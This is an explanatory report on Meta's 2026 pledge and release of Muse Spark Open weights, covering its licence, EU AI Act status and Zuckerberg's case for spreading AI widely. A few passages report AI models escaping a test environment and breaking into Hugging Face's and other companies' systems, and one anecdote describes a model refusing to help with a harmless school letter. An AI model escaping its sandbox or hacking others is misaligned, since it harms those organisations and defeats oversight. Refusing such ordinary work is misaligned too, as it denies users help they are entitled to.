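# Meta's August 2026 pledge to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2

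## Open weights, Llama and the closed Muse Spark

From 2023 to 2025, Meta gave away its main large language models, the Llama series. It stopped in April 2026, when it launched the first model in its Muse Spark line as a closed product. On 10 August 2026, it promised to publish the weights of one version, Muse Spark 1.2, so that anyone could download and run the model. It did so on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open.

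### What a person with the weights can do

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. The weights start out random. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a computer compares each prediction with what really came next and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Everything the model has learned by the end is in the weights, which are stored in ordinary files that anyone with access can copy. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

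With a closed model, those files stay on the developer's computers. Outsiders use the model through an app, or through a paid interface (an API) that lets their own programs send it requests. Meta's API is typical. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) explains that a customer signs up, receives a key that identifies the account, sends requests to Meta's servers and pays for each token, which is a word or part of one.

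In the Fortune article *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that people can download for free, run on their own equipment and modify as they wish. People who run a model on their own equipment can keep their data private. A hospital, for example, could run the model on a machine with no outside connection, so that no patient records would reach Meta.

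Modifying the model usually means training it further. PyTorch is a free programming library that much of the field uses. On the day Muse Spark Open appeared, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of the answers its new owner wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Some companies sell fine-tuning for their closed models but limit what the customer can change. A person with the weights can change anything about the model, including its trained refusal of dangerous requests.

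The copy is also permanent. A company can retire a closed model, raise its price or change its behavior overnight, and businesses that have built products on it have to adapt. No one can do this to weights that someone else has downloaded, so a developer also can't take back a release it regrets.

Running an open-weight model still costs money, because whoever runs it has to buy or rent the hardware, which is a serious expense for the largest models. Many users therefore pay a hosting company to run the model. They give up some of the privacy of running it themselves, but they can still choose the host.

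"Open weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though people in the industry often use the two interchangeably. Developers of open-source software publish its human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be the training data and training code, which someone would need to rebuild the model or check what went into it. Someone with only the weights can alter the model but cannot do either of those things. Meta's executives nonetheless say "open source" when they mean downloadable weights, and press reports vary. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) explained "closed" as meaning that Meta would not publish the model's design and code, though the missing weights mattered more to most developers.

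### How developers make large models cheaper to run

Size is the main obstacle to running a model at home or in a small company. Developers have several ways around it, and Meta used all the common ones in its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025.

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many smaller parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The weights used for a given token are its active parameters. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical review of the series, describes the two released sizes of Llama 4. Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Maverick has 400 billion, but both use only 17 billion per token. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion, or about 5%. The active count largely determines how much computing each token takes. Keeping it low does little to reduce memory use, because the next token may need different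 experts, so the whole model has to stay available.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits. Scout's 109 billion weights fill about 218 gigabytes at the common 16 bits per weight, and about 55 at 4 bits. The usual version of Nvidia's H100, a standard processor for AI work, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Scout fits on a single H100 with 4-bit quantization, as Meta said in its Llama 4 announcement. Quantization makes the weights less precise, which sometimes lowers the model's quality.

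Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A small model can gain some of a large one's ability this way, at a much lower cost than training it from scratch. Meta distilled both Scout and Maverick from a much larger "teacher" model called Behemoth, according to McKay's *Meta Launches Llama 4*.

### Llama, from leak to disappointment

Meta's first open-weight success was partly an accident. It released Llama 1 in February 2023 to researchers only, to show that a smaller model could match much larger ones such as OpenAI's GPT-3. On 3 March someone leaked the weights on the message board 4chan, and hobbyists were soon running the model on home computers. Meta then adopted open release as a policy. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a licence that let most organizations run the model themselves for commercial purposes. Llama 3 followed in April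 2024, and a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 followed that July. The technology news site VentureBeat, which is the source for this history, considered the 405-billion-parameter model level with the best closed models of the time.

VentureBeat reported that Llama models had reached 1.2 billion downloads by early 2026, with about a million more each day. Downloads overstate the number of users because one team or automated system may fetch the same files repeatedly, but many companies and researchers had built on Llama. VentureBeat also reported that running Llama oneself cost 88% less than paying for a closed model. The saving depends heavily on how busy the hardware is, and a company that uses a model only occasionally might save nothing.

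Kahn recalls that critics "widely panned" Llama 4, and part of the problem was how Meta had presented it. Meta later admitted that it had obtained some of its published benchmark scores with special versions of the model, tuned for particular tasks, while the version that the public could download did worse. Critics also made a graver accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test answers. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) notes that a Meta executive denied this in 2025. Meta's admission does not settle the question, since a company can pick a flattering version of a model without having trained any version on the test answers. Meta announced Behemoth, the teacher model, while it was still in training and never released it.

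Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by rebuilding the company's AI work around new people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He and Zuckerberg recruited researchers from rival companies, with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Over about nine months, the new team replaced Meta's training software, model design and data preparation. The resulting model, known internally as Avocado, was delayed after it fell short of rivals in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026).

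### The closed launch of April 2026

Meta launched the model as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. People could use it in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website, with WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta's smart glasses to follow. Meta gave a few selected partners a private preview of an API, but gave nobody outside the company the weights. Kahn pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more closed than its main competitors, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold API access to any developer who would pay. Meta also withheld the number of parameters, the architecture and the training data, as the newsletter The Batch noted in *Life After Llama*. Anyone who downloaded Llama's files could see its parameter count and architecture.

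Meta's leaders said that open models would come, but with varying firmness. The company's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), said "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Wang wrote on X of "plans to open-source future versions". Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). None of them named a version, a date or a licence. Zuckerberg's statement would have been true even if Meta had opened only a small side model and kept its best ones closed. Meta's longer technical post for specialist readers, published the same day and also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), did not mention open models. In May, Wang said that Muse Spark itself was unsuitable for open release.

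Meta gave no reason for the change in either of its launch posts. The Next Web suggested that a company that publishes its models also gives competitors its design improvements, which puts it at a disadvantage while it is trying to catch up with them. This is a journalist's inference, but it fits the timing. Llama 4 was open but weak, and its Maverick model scored 18 on an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Muse Spark scored 52, so Meta again had something that rivals might want to copy.

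### How developers took it

People who had built on Llama could still use their copies in April 2026, and a Meta spokesperson told VentureBeat that the current Llama models would "continue to be available as open source". This was an easy assurance to give, because many people already had the files on their own computers. VentureBeat had asked whether Meta would go on developing Llama, and the spokesperson did not address that. The question mattered because a company whose product runs on Llama needs a better Llama every year or so to keep up with competitors who rent the newest closed models. If no new Llama was coming, the company would have to move to another developer's open models or start paying for a closed one.

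*Life After Llama* reported concern among these developers and called Meta's retreat as the leading American champion of open weights "a significant loss for the developer community". VentureBeat found developers skeptical of the promise to open later versions and divided over why Meta had changed course. Some thought the change was necessary after Llama 4 failed to win developers over. Others thought Meta was shutting people out as soon as it had a model worth having. Neither outlet counted opinions, so it is hard to know how common each view was.

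Some Llama users had probably begun to leave already. VentureBeat reported that by late 2025, models from Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek made up 41% of downloads on platforms like Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In early 2026, newer Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, beat Llama 4 Maverick on tests of general knowledge and coding. Good open-weight models were still available to developers in April 2026, but the strongest were less likely than before to be American.

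De Paola and colleagues, who work with outside developers at Meta, remembered the reaction differently. They wrote in July that the response to Muse Spark had been "immediate and consistent: give us a way to build with it". They were introducing a paid product at the time and had good reason to say developers wanted it. Their account is still likely to be partly true, because many developers have never run a model on their own hardware and don't wish to, and in April they had no way to access Muse Spark.

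### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

Meta opened paid access on 9 July 2026 with the release of Muse Spark 1.1, which was better at coding and operating other software. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) also announced a public preview of Meta's API, initially for developers in the United States. The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. The API accepted requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so a programmer could switch from either company by changing little more than a web address, a key and a model name. Meta was now selling access to a closed model much as its rivals did, and its announcement did not mention open weights.

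Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 less than a month later, on 5 August. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) and the programmer Simon Willison covered the launch that day. The new version was mainly a coding update, and Meta had trained it together with Muse Code, a new program that carries out software tasks for users.

Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* that Meta offered the model at two prices. The standard price was the same as for version 1.1. Customers who agreed to let Meta use their data to improve its products paid $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, a discount of more than 90%. Someone running the model on their own machine would not face that choice, but on 5 August nobody outside Meta could run it that way. Meta had released three versions of Muse Spark in four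 months without publishing the weights for any of them.

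## What Meta promised in August and released in October

Meta made its pledge on Monday 10 August 2026, five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed product. The same day it released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and published a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg on the future of AI. Press reports gave the pledge only a sentence or two and did not all describe it in the same terms, which matters for judging whether Meta kept it.

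### The terms of the pledge

Axios' *Zuckerberg*, which drew on an interview with Zuckerberg before the essay came out, gives the most specific account. It reported that Meta would open the weights for "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta "plans to open the weights" of Muse Spark 1.2, but gave no date and did not mention a special version.

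Wang also said that Muse Spark 1.2 would have an open-weight version, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Two months later, Nathan Lambert, who covers open models in his newsletter Interconnects, recalled a post in which Wang said that Meta was preparing to release the model's weights (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026).

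These are all paraphrases, so Meta's own words may have been firmer or looser. The accounts agree on the version number, so anyone could check whether Meta had opened Muse Spark 1.2. In April, Meta's leaders had spoken only of "future versions" and "new open source models". The accounts agree less on how firm the commitment was, since saying that Meta "will" open the model implies a stronger promise than saying that it "plans to" or is "preparing to".

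The words "a version of" left Meta the most options. It could train the model further before releasing it, or release a smaller or less precise copy, and still have done what Axios reported. Someone who read only Nolan's article would have expected the same model that Meta's customers were already renting. The difference matters to developers who have tested a product on the rented model and want to move it to their own machines, because even modest retraining can change how a model answers. Both Axios and Constellation Research mention a "version", so the qualification probably came from Meta.

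"Coming weeks" is also vague. Most readers would probably have guessed about a month, but Meta had not committed to a date. Neither Axios nor Nolan reported what licence the model would carry or what documentation would come with it. Those details largely determine how useful the weights are to a business. A company may be unable to use even a very good model if the licence rules out its line of work.

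Zuckerberg's statement, as Axios reported it, was broader than the company's. He said that Meta would resume releasing some open-source models now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was up and running. The release of Muse Glimmer alone would have made that true. Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* mainly argues for spreading powerful AI widely. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases. That process could in principle have stopped the release of Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta was promising, but Axios reported no such condition on the pledge.

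On 10 August, Nolan called Muse Spark 1.2 Meta's most advanced model on the market, which was true then but not for long. Axios that day called the two models "the largest American open-source models". That can't be right for Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, because Meta had released a Llama model with 405 billion two years earlier.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta put Muse Glimmer's weights on Hugging Face on the day of the announcement, along with developer documentation. Nolan reports that Meta distilled the model from Muse Spark, so some of the closed model's ability reached the public two months before its weights did.

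Meta designed Glimmer for people's own computers. According to Verdict, it runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single consumer graphics card. Meta suggested using it for coding, grading other models' answers and running agents all the time. An agent is a program in which a model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. IT-Online reported Meta's argument that running such a model locally allows it to work without an internet connection. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) also recommended it for private work such as document analysis.

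Glimmer accepts images as well as text. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka explained that it is a dense model, meaning it uses all 30 billion parameters for every token. Raschka therefore thought it fairer to compare Glimmer with Alibaba's dense Qwen3.6 27B than with a mixture-of-experts Qwen model of about the same total size. Glimmer can take in about 131,000 tokens at a time. Raschka found this reasonable but a little short for agents, which build up long records of their work, and noted that Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4 handle twice as much.

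Meta chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called it "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

### From the pledge to the release

Meta's next large model, Muse Spark 1.3, came on 2 September. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Wang called it Meta's biggest jump in performance yet. Wang said it beat every Chinese model then available, wrote code better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Constantin cautioned that such comparisons are hard to check. Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2.

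After 23 days, the pledge no longer covered Meta's best model. Meta had not broken the pledge, which applied only to version 1.2. But the people who welcomed it in August had heard that Meta would release the weights of its most advanced model, so the promise was now worth less to them.

According to Lambert's chronology, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and its competitor Zhipu AI released another, GLM-5.3, on 18 August, eight days after Meta's pledge. Lambert ranked both above the model that Meta eventually published. A developer who wanted a strong open-weight model in late August did not need to wait for Meta, unless they wanted an American one.

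On 12 October Meta announced two more closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported Meta's claim that they rivaled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Meta had left unsettled whether it would open version 1.3, but it wants to keep Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

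Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three days after Wonder and 66 days after the pledge. By then Meta had at least three stronger models, all closed. The order suggests that Meta was more comfortable giving away a model once it had something better to sell. The timing could also be a coincidence, because the extra training Meta gave the open version took time.

Lambert notes that Reflection in the United States and Mistral in France announced models in the same week. Both published their models' scores before their weights, so Meta was still able to release the weights of a stronger model first.

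### How the release compares with the promise

There was some doubt at first about which model Meta had released. Meta's announcement calls it "the open-weight version of Muse Spark" and does not give a version number. The model came out six weeks after Muse Spark 1.3, and Lambert says many observers suspected that it was a newer model that safety training had damaged.

The evidence suggests that Meta built Muse Spark Open from version 1.2. Meta's PyTorch team titled its post "Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights" and described the release as building on the one in August. In *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, Riley (2026) reported that Meta started from version 1.2 and then added safety training. Lambert reached the same view from the test results. Muse Spark Open scored one point below version 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, a small loss consistent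 with some extra training on the same model.

According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as version 1.3, which may explain part of the confusion. A base model is the product of the first and usually longest stage of training, and developers can make several finished models from one base by training it further in different ways. Outsiders now have a model that shares its base with version 1.3, which Meta had not decided to open, but they do not have the later training that made version 1.3 better.

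Meta kept the central promise, and the phrase "a version of" was accurate, because the downloadable weights differ from those customers had been renting since 5 August. A business moving from the rented model to its own copy can expect similar ability but some differences in behavior, particularly in what the model refuses to do.

Meta took sixty-six days, or nearly nine and a half weeks, which is longer than many readers would have expected. That is just about compatible with "coming weeks", though someone using the phrase in early August would not usually mean the middle of October. Meta missed no deadline because it had never set one, but the delay probably made the release less useful to developers, since open models date quickly.

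Meta made the model more widely available than it had promised. It listed Hugging Face and the model catalogues of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places to download the weights. Seven companies, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, offered the model through their own paid interfaces from the first day, so developers could use it without having the hardware to run it.

Meta released the weights before its full evaluation report, which it said would be "available soon". On the day of the release, it published a model card, which is a short description of a model and its test results, and a separate report on how it had run its evaluations. The order matters because Meta could not take back the weights if readers of the full report found a serious problem.

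In April, Meta had declined to give Muse Spark's parameter count or architecture. With the release, it gave the total and active parameter counts, and developers could examine the architecture in the files.

The licence is harder to compare with the pledge, because neither Axios nor Nolan reported any terms for it. Developers' only guide was Glimmer's licence, and anyone who expected the same one for the larger model would have been disappointed in October.

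### The Muse Model License

Meta wrote a new licence for the release, the Muse Model License, and posted it with the weights on Hugging Face. Meta said the licence's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. The limits on commercial use do not affect most individuals and small companies, but they may affect larger companies and those that sell access to models.

Riley reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in software they sell. Lambert adds that the licence permits internal research and internal applications. For example, a law firm could run Muse Spark Open on its own machines to search its files, and a small software company could build it into a program for accountants, both without paying Meta.

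Under the main commercial limit, as Riley describes it, a company that sells Muse Spark Open as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over a 12-month period. Lambert instead describes the limit as $20 million a month across the whole business of a company deploying the model.

A hosting company with revenue of $100 million a year earns a little over $8 million a month, so it would need an agreement under Riley's reading but not under Lambert's. Lambert's wording also suggests that the limit applies to any company deploying the model, which could include a large software company that never sells hosting. But Lambert says such limits are meant to set up revenue-sharing agreements with companies that resell access to a model, which fits Riley's narrower reading better. Riley's 12-month figure also seems more likely, since a limit of $20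 million a month would let many hosting companies avoid sharing any revenue. A company near either limit would need to check the licence's wording with a lawyer.

Meta has a clear commercial reason for this clause. Once the weights are public, a hosting company can sell the same model that Meta sells through its API, without having paid to train it. The separate agreement gives Meta a way to ask for part of that income. Meta calls five of the companies that offered Muse Spark Open on the first day its "Hosted Inference Partners", so they have presumably agreed terms already. The terms could affect what users pay, because a host that shares revenue with Meta may charge more to make up for it.

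Any product built on the model must display a label, which Riley gives as "Built with Muse Spark Open". The label is easy to add, but some companies dislike telling customers whose model they use. Lambert notes that Meta had a similar rule for Llama and Moonshot AI has tried one for Kimi, but says "almost no one complies".

The licence also forbids certain uses. Riley names military and critical infrastructure uses, and Lambert says that everyone who takes the model must agree to an acceptable use policy. An electricity company, for instance, could not use the model to control its grid, even if it had tested the model thoroughly and judged it safe. Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, so these bans will mostly influence organizations with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and will do little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

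Lambert found a further complication, which is that the terms apply to the model's outputs as well as its derivatives. One derivative is a quantized, or compressed, copy offered by the software company Unsloth. The page for Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* lists the same Muse Model License, so anyone who downloads that copy takes on the original conditions.

Outputs are more awkward, because developers often use a strong model to write synthetic data, meaning artificial examples for training another model. A company might have Muse Spark Open write a million programming exercises with solutions, then train its own small model on them. This is a form of distillation, which is one of the most valuable uses of a large open model and which Meta itself used to make Glimmer. If the licence covers outputs, the small model might have to carry Meta's label and be bound by Meta's list of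 forbidden uses, even though it contains none of Meta's weights. Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether companies can safely use Muse Spark Open this way, so a cautious company may well choose a different model.

Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, raises none of these problems. It lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work for any purpose, and it grants rights under the contributors' patents. People who pass the work on have to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they changed. Lawyers have known the text since 2004, and many companies approve software under it almost automatically.

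The old Llama licences fall between the two. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is a typical example. The table compares its main terms with those of the two Muse models.

| | Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) | Llama 3.2 (Meta's community licence) | Muse Spark Open (Muse Model License) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement | Nobody | Companies whose products had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Hosting companies with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months, according to Riley |
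| Label on products | None | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
| Forbidden uses | None | A list that includes military and critical infrastructure uses | A list that includes military and critical infrastructure uses |
| Training other models on the outputs | No conditions | Allowed, but a model that is distributed must have a name beginning with "Llama" | The licence terms extend to outputs, according to Lambert |

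The first row shows the biggest change from Llama. Only a handful of companies have 700 million monthly users, and most of them compete with Meta. The Llama licence kept those few from using Meta's work freely, but it let ordinary hosting companies sell access to Llama and keep all the income. A $20 million limit affects much smaller companies. Meta seems to have moved from keeping its largest rivals away from its models to earning money from the companies that host them.

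The new licence may be more generous to people and companies based in the European Union. Meta did not license them the sizes of Llama 3.2 that could read images, only the text-only ones. Muse Spark Open handles images, audio and video, and Lambert's list of its restrictions contains no such exclusion.

Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. No court has tested the text. Lambert thinks licences have not yet decided which models people adopt, but he considers complicated custom terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. That seems right, particularly for large customers. A bank's legal department may take months to review an unclear clause about outputs that a hobbyist can ignore, and several competing models have simpler terms.

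### Whether the release counts as open source in the European Union

Open-source developers generally hold that a licence has to allow use for any purpose. By that standard, Lambert writes, the acceptable use policy alone makes Muse Spark Open "extremely not open-source". Meta's PyTorch team nonetheless called it "a top open source choice for safety". In most places this disagreement is only about terminology, but it has legal consequences in the European Union because the AI Act regulates some open-source models more lightly than others.

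Article 53 of the Act places four main duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. The provider must keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see, give useful information to companies that build the model into their own products, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the material it used for training.

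As Constantin explains, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, which concern documentation, but not from the duties on copyright and training material. The reasoning is that people can study a published model themselves, so they have less need of documentation from the company that made it. But published weights do not reveal the training data, so they don't help an author find out whether a company trained on their books.

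To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must also be free and open-source, which under the Act means it lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 list terms that disqualify a licence, including limits based on the number of users and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

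The Muse Model License very probably fails this test. A hosting company above the revenue limit needs a separate agreement before it can sell the model as a service, which is close to the Commission's example. The Llama licence would also have failed because of its limit of 700 million users. Muse Glimmer should pass, since Apache 2.0 has no such terms and Meta has published the weights and documentation. Meta's two open-weight releases of 2026 can therefore have different legal positions in Europe, even though press reports describe both as open.

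Even with a better licence, Muse Spark Open might not have qualified for the exemption, which does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act uses this term for the most capable general-purpose models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider can argue that its model should not count despite passing this threshold, and the Commission can add a model below it.

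A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of where Muse Spark Open stands. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. With 42 billion active parameters, the model would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 42 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 10^25

Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, a much smaller model, on roughly that many tokens in 2025. The estimate also leaves out later reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of computing in a model built for coding and agents. Muse Spark Open could well be above the threshold, but confirming that would require Meta's actual figures. Constantin assumed that a frontier release of this kind would fall in the systemic-risk group.

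The exemption is narrower for these models because openness does not deal with the danger that the extra rules address. If a model can help someone attack a computer network, publishing its weights lets researchers study that ability but also gives it to everyone who downloads the files. According to the Act's preamble, a provider may also find it harder to take the necessary measures after releasing a model openly. Providers of systemic-risk models must therefore supply all the documentation required by Article 53, whatever their licence. They must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and they must reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

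The last duty is an odd fit for a model whose weights anyone can download. Security rules for a closed model are partly meant to prevent theft. Preventing theft no longer helps once the weights are public, so most of the protection has to come from the company's testing before release.

The loss of the exemption is mostly good news for European companies building on Muse Spark Open, because Meta has to explain to them what the model can and cannot do. It would not have to do this if the model qualified as open source. As of September, Meta had not decided whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Under these rules, releasing the weights of a model that strong would be unlikely to spare Meta any European paperwork.

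## Why Meta said it would open the weights

Lighter European regulation can't have been much of a reason for the release, since Muse Spark Open probably does not qualify for it. Zuckerberg gave his reasons in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on the day of the pledge. Most of the essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, and who should control it. Only a few paragraphs are about open models, so readers have to infer how the general argument leads to publishing a particular one.

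Meta argued that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could serve everyone. It also argued that if many people and institutions have powerful AI, they will keep one another in check, and that the people defending society against misuse will have more computing power than the attackers. It concluded that releasing AI widely is safer than leaving it in a few hands. Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were raising.

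### Conflicting values

Zuckerberg argued against the idea that researchers could, given enough time, build one superintelligence with good values and then rely on it. He wrote that people want different things, so any such system would have to put some people's values above others'. He gave the example of a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school, on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He did not name the model, so nobody can check the story, but many people would dislike a product that imposed an opinion on a question like that.

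Almost everyone opposes the dangers that most worry safety researchers, such as the release of a deadly virus, so a developer can train a model to refuse to help with them without taking sides between rival ideas of a good life. Users' aims can also be bad in more ordinary ways. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, asked in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) what happens if people value bullying or want help planning the oppression of a whole community. An AI that shared only its user's goals would help them.

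Zuckerberg accepts "important legal and safety boundaries", so the disagreement is over how many limits there should be and who sets them. Open weights give users more say in that decision, because they can try to train the limits away. The conflict between people's values is a good reason to want several developers with different outlooks, but a weaker reason to publish weights, because a person who dislikes one closed model's answers about testing can already switch to another.

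### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg used lawyers as an example of how people with AI would check one another. He argued that a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money.

Two people with the same model do not necessarily have equal power. A large company could run thousands of copies for weeks to prepare a case, while its opponent might afford only an hour. Zuckerberg himself plans to auction extra computing. Austin pointed out that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and that a third of the world's people have no internet access. Zuckerberg answers that Meta will offer free versions to billions of people. He is probably right about ordinary disputes, since even a limited free version would greatly help a tenant who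 now faces a landlord's lawyer alone.

The example also depends on a court. Two lawyers check each other because a judge applies rules and both sides have to obey the verdict, but there is no judge over groups with superintelligent hacking tools. The Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author disclosed being engaged to an Anthropic employee, compares the idea to the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which civil war results when a second side gets dragons.

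Another worry is that people may not control the AI they have. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, raised this after incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quoted him asking why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. If AI systems can escape their users' control, giving them to more people creates more chances for that to happen.

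Zuckerberg gave two replies to this kind of worry. He expects many AI agents with different goals to restrain one another, as competitors do in an economy. He also argued that people will not adopt agents they can't trust, so developers will have solved the problem by the time billions of people use and scrutinize them. The second reply is weak because people often adopt products whose faults appear later, and an agent could be helpful for years before it had a chance to do serious damage.

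Zuckerberg himself described a case in which the balance could fail. An AI system that improved itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else with a fraction of the world's computers. His remedy is for Meta and other companies to build a lot of computing capacity and devote most of it to people's own goals. Publishing weights would help little, because the balance would depend on who had the computers.

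### Attack and defence

Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example follows the same reasoning as the one about lawyers. He argued that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems. He expects defenders to have the advantage because they will have more computing power to run the same models, and sometimes better models.

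An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial closed models, their security safeguards blocked the work, so the company used open models on its own machines instead.

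Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, though. A small hospital has none and may take months to install a published fix, and an attacker needs to find only one hospital that hasn't installed it. For the near term, Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies lend engineers to the government to secure critical systems, and give it unfinished versions of new models so that officials can find weaknesses before the public release. This would give defenders a useful head start, but only because the government would have the strongest models before everyone else.

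Biology is a harder case for Zuckerberg. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if all went well. More computing power would be of limited help to defenders, because a model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

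Zuckerberg gave a partial reply in his essay, writing that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He proposed that governments control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He added that developers should change their approach if harmful examples began to appear.

The historical record is less reassuring than it sounds, because biological attacks may have been rare partly for lack of skill, which AI could supply. Controls on materials are a good idea whether or not anyone publishes weights, but they would not help much against an attack that used common materials. Waiting for harmful examples is the weakest part of the reply. As Platformer objected, the essay offers no solution for a harm that people cannot recover and learn from, such as an engineered pandemic.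 This matters more for open models, because a developer cannot withdraw the copies after the first attack.

Zuckerberg's claim about defenders is therefore plausible for cybersecurity but doubtful for biology. The safety of publishing a model depends heavily on how much it could help someone attempting a biological attack, and the general argument about power doesn't show how much that is.

### What an older model distributes

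Even if all the premises were true, they would favour giving people the best AI available. Meta instead gave away Muse Spark 1.2 after building stronger models, and kept Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder closed. The technology writer M.G. Siegler expected something like this in August. His *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* described a common American practice of releasing a model closed and opening it later. He guessed that if Meta's next model matched the best available, Meta would keep its weights and use it to train a different model for open release, so the public would not get Meta's best model.

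Zuckerberg can reply that he promised wide access and only "some" open-source models. Meta sells or gives away access to its closed models, and most people will never run a model themselves. But Meta sets the terms of access through its products, which is a form of the concentration he warns about.

A better reply is that an older open model still limits what powerful companies can do. If a developer raises its prices or cuts off a customer, the customer can use the open model instead. The delay also leaves defenders with better models than the ones attackers can download, as Zuckerberg's argument about defence requires. But the longer Meta waits, the less the release spreads power, and a model old enough to be clearly safe may be too weak to counterbalance any powerful company.

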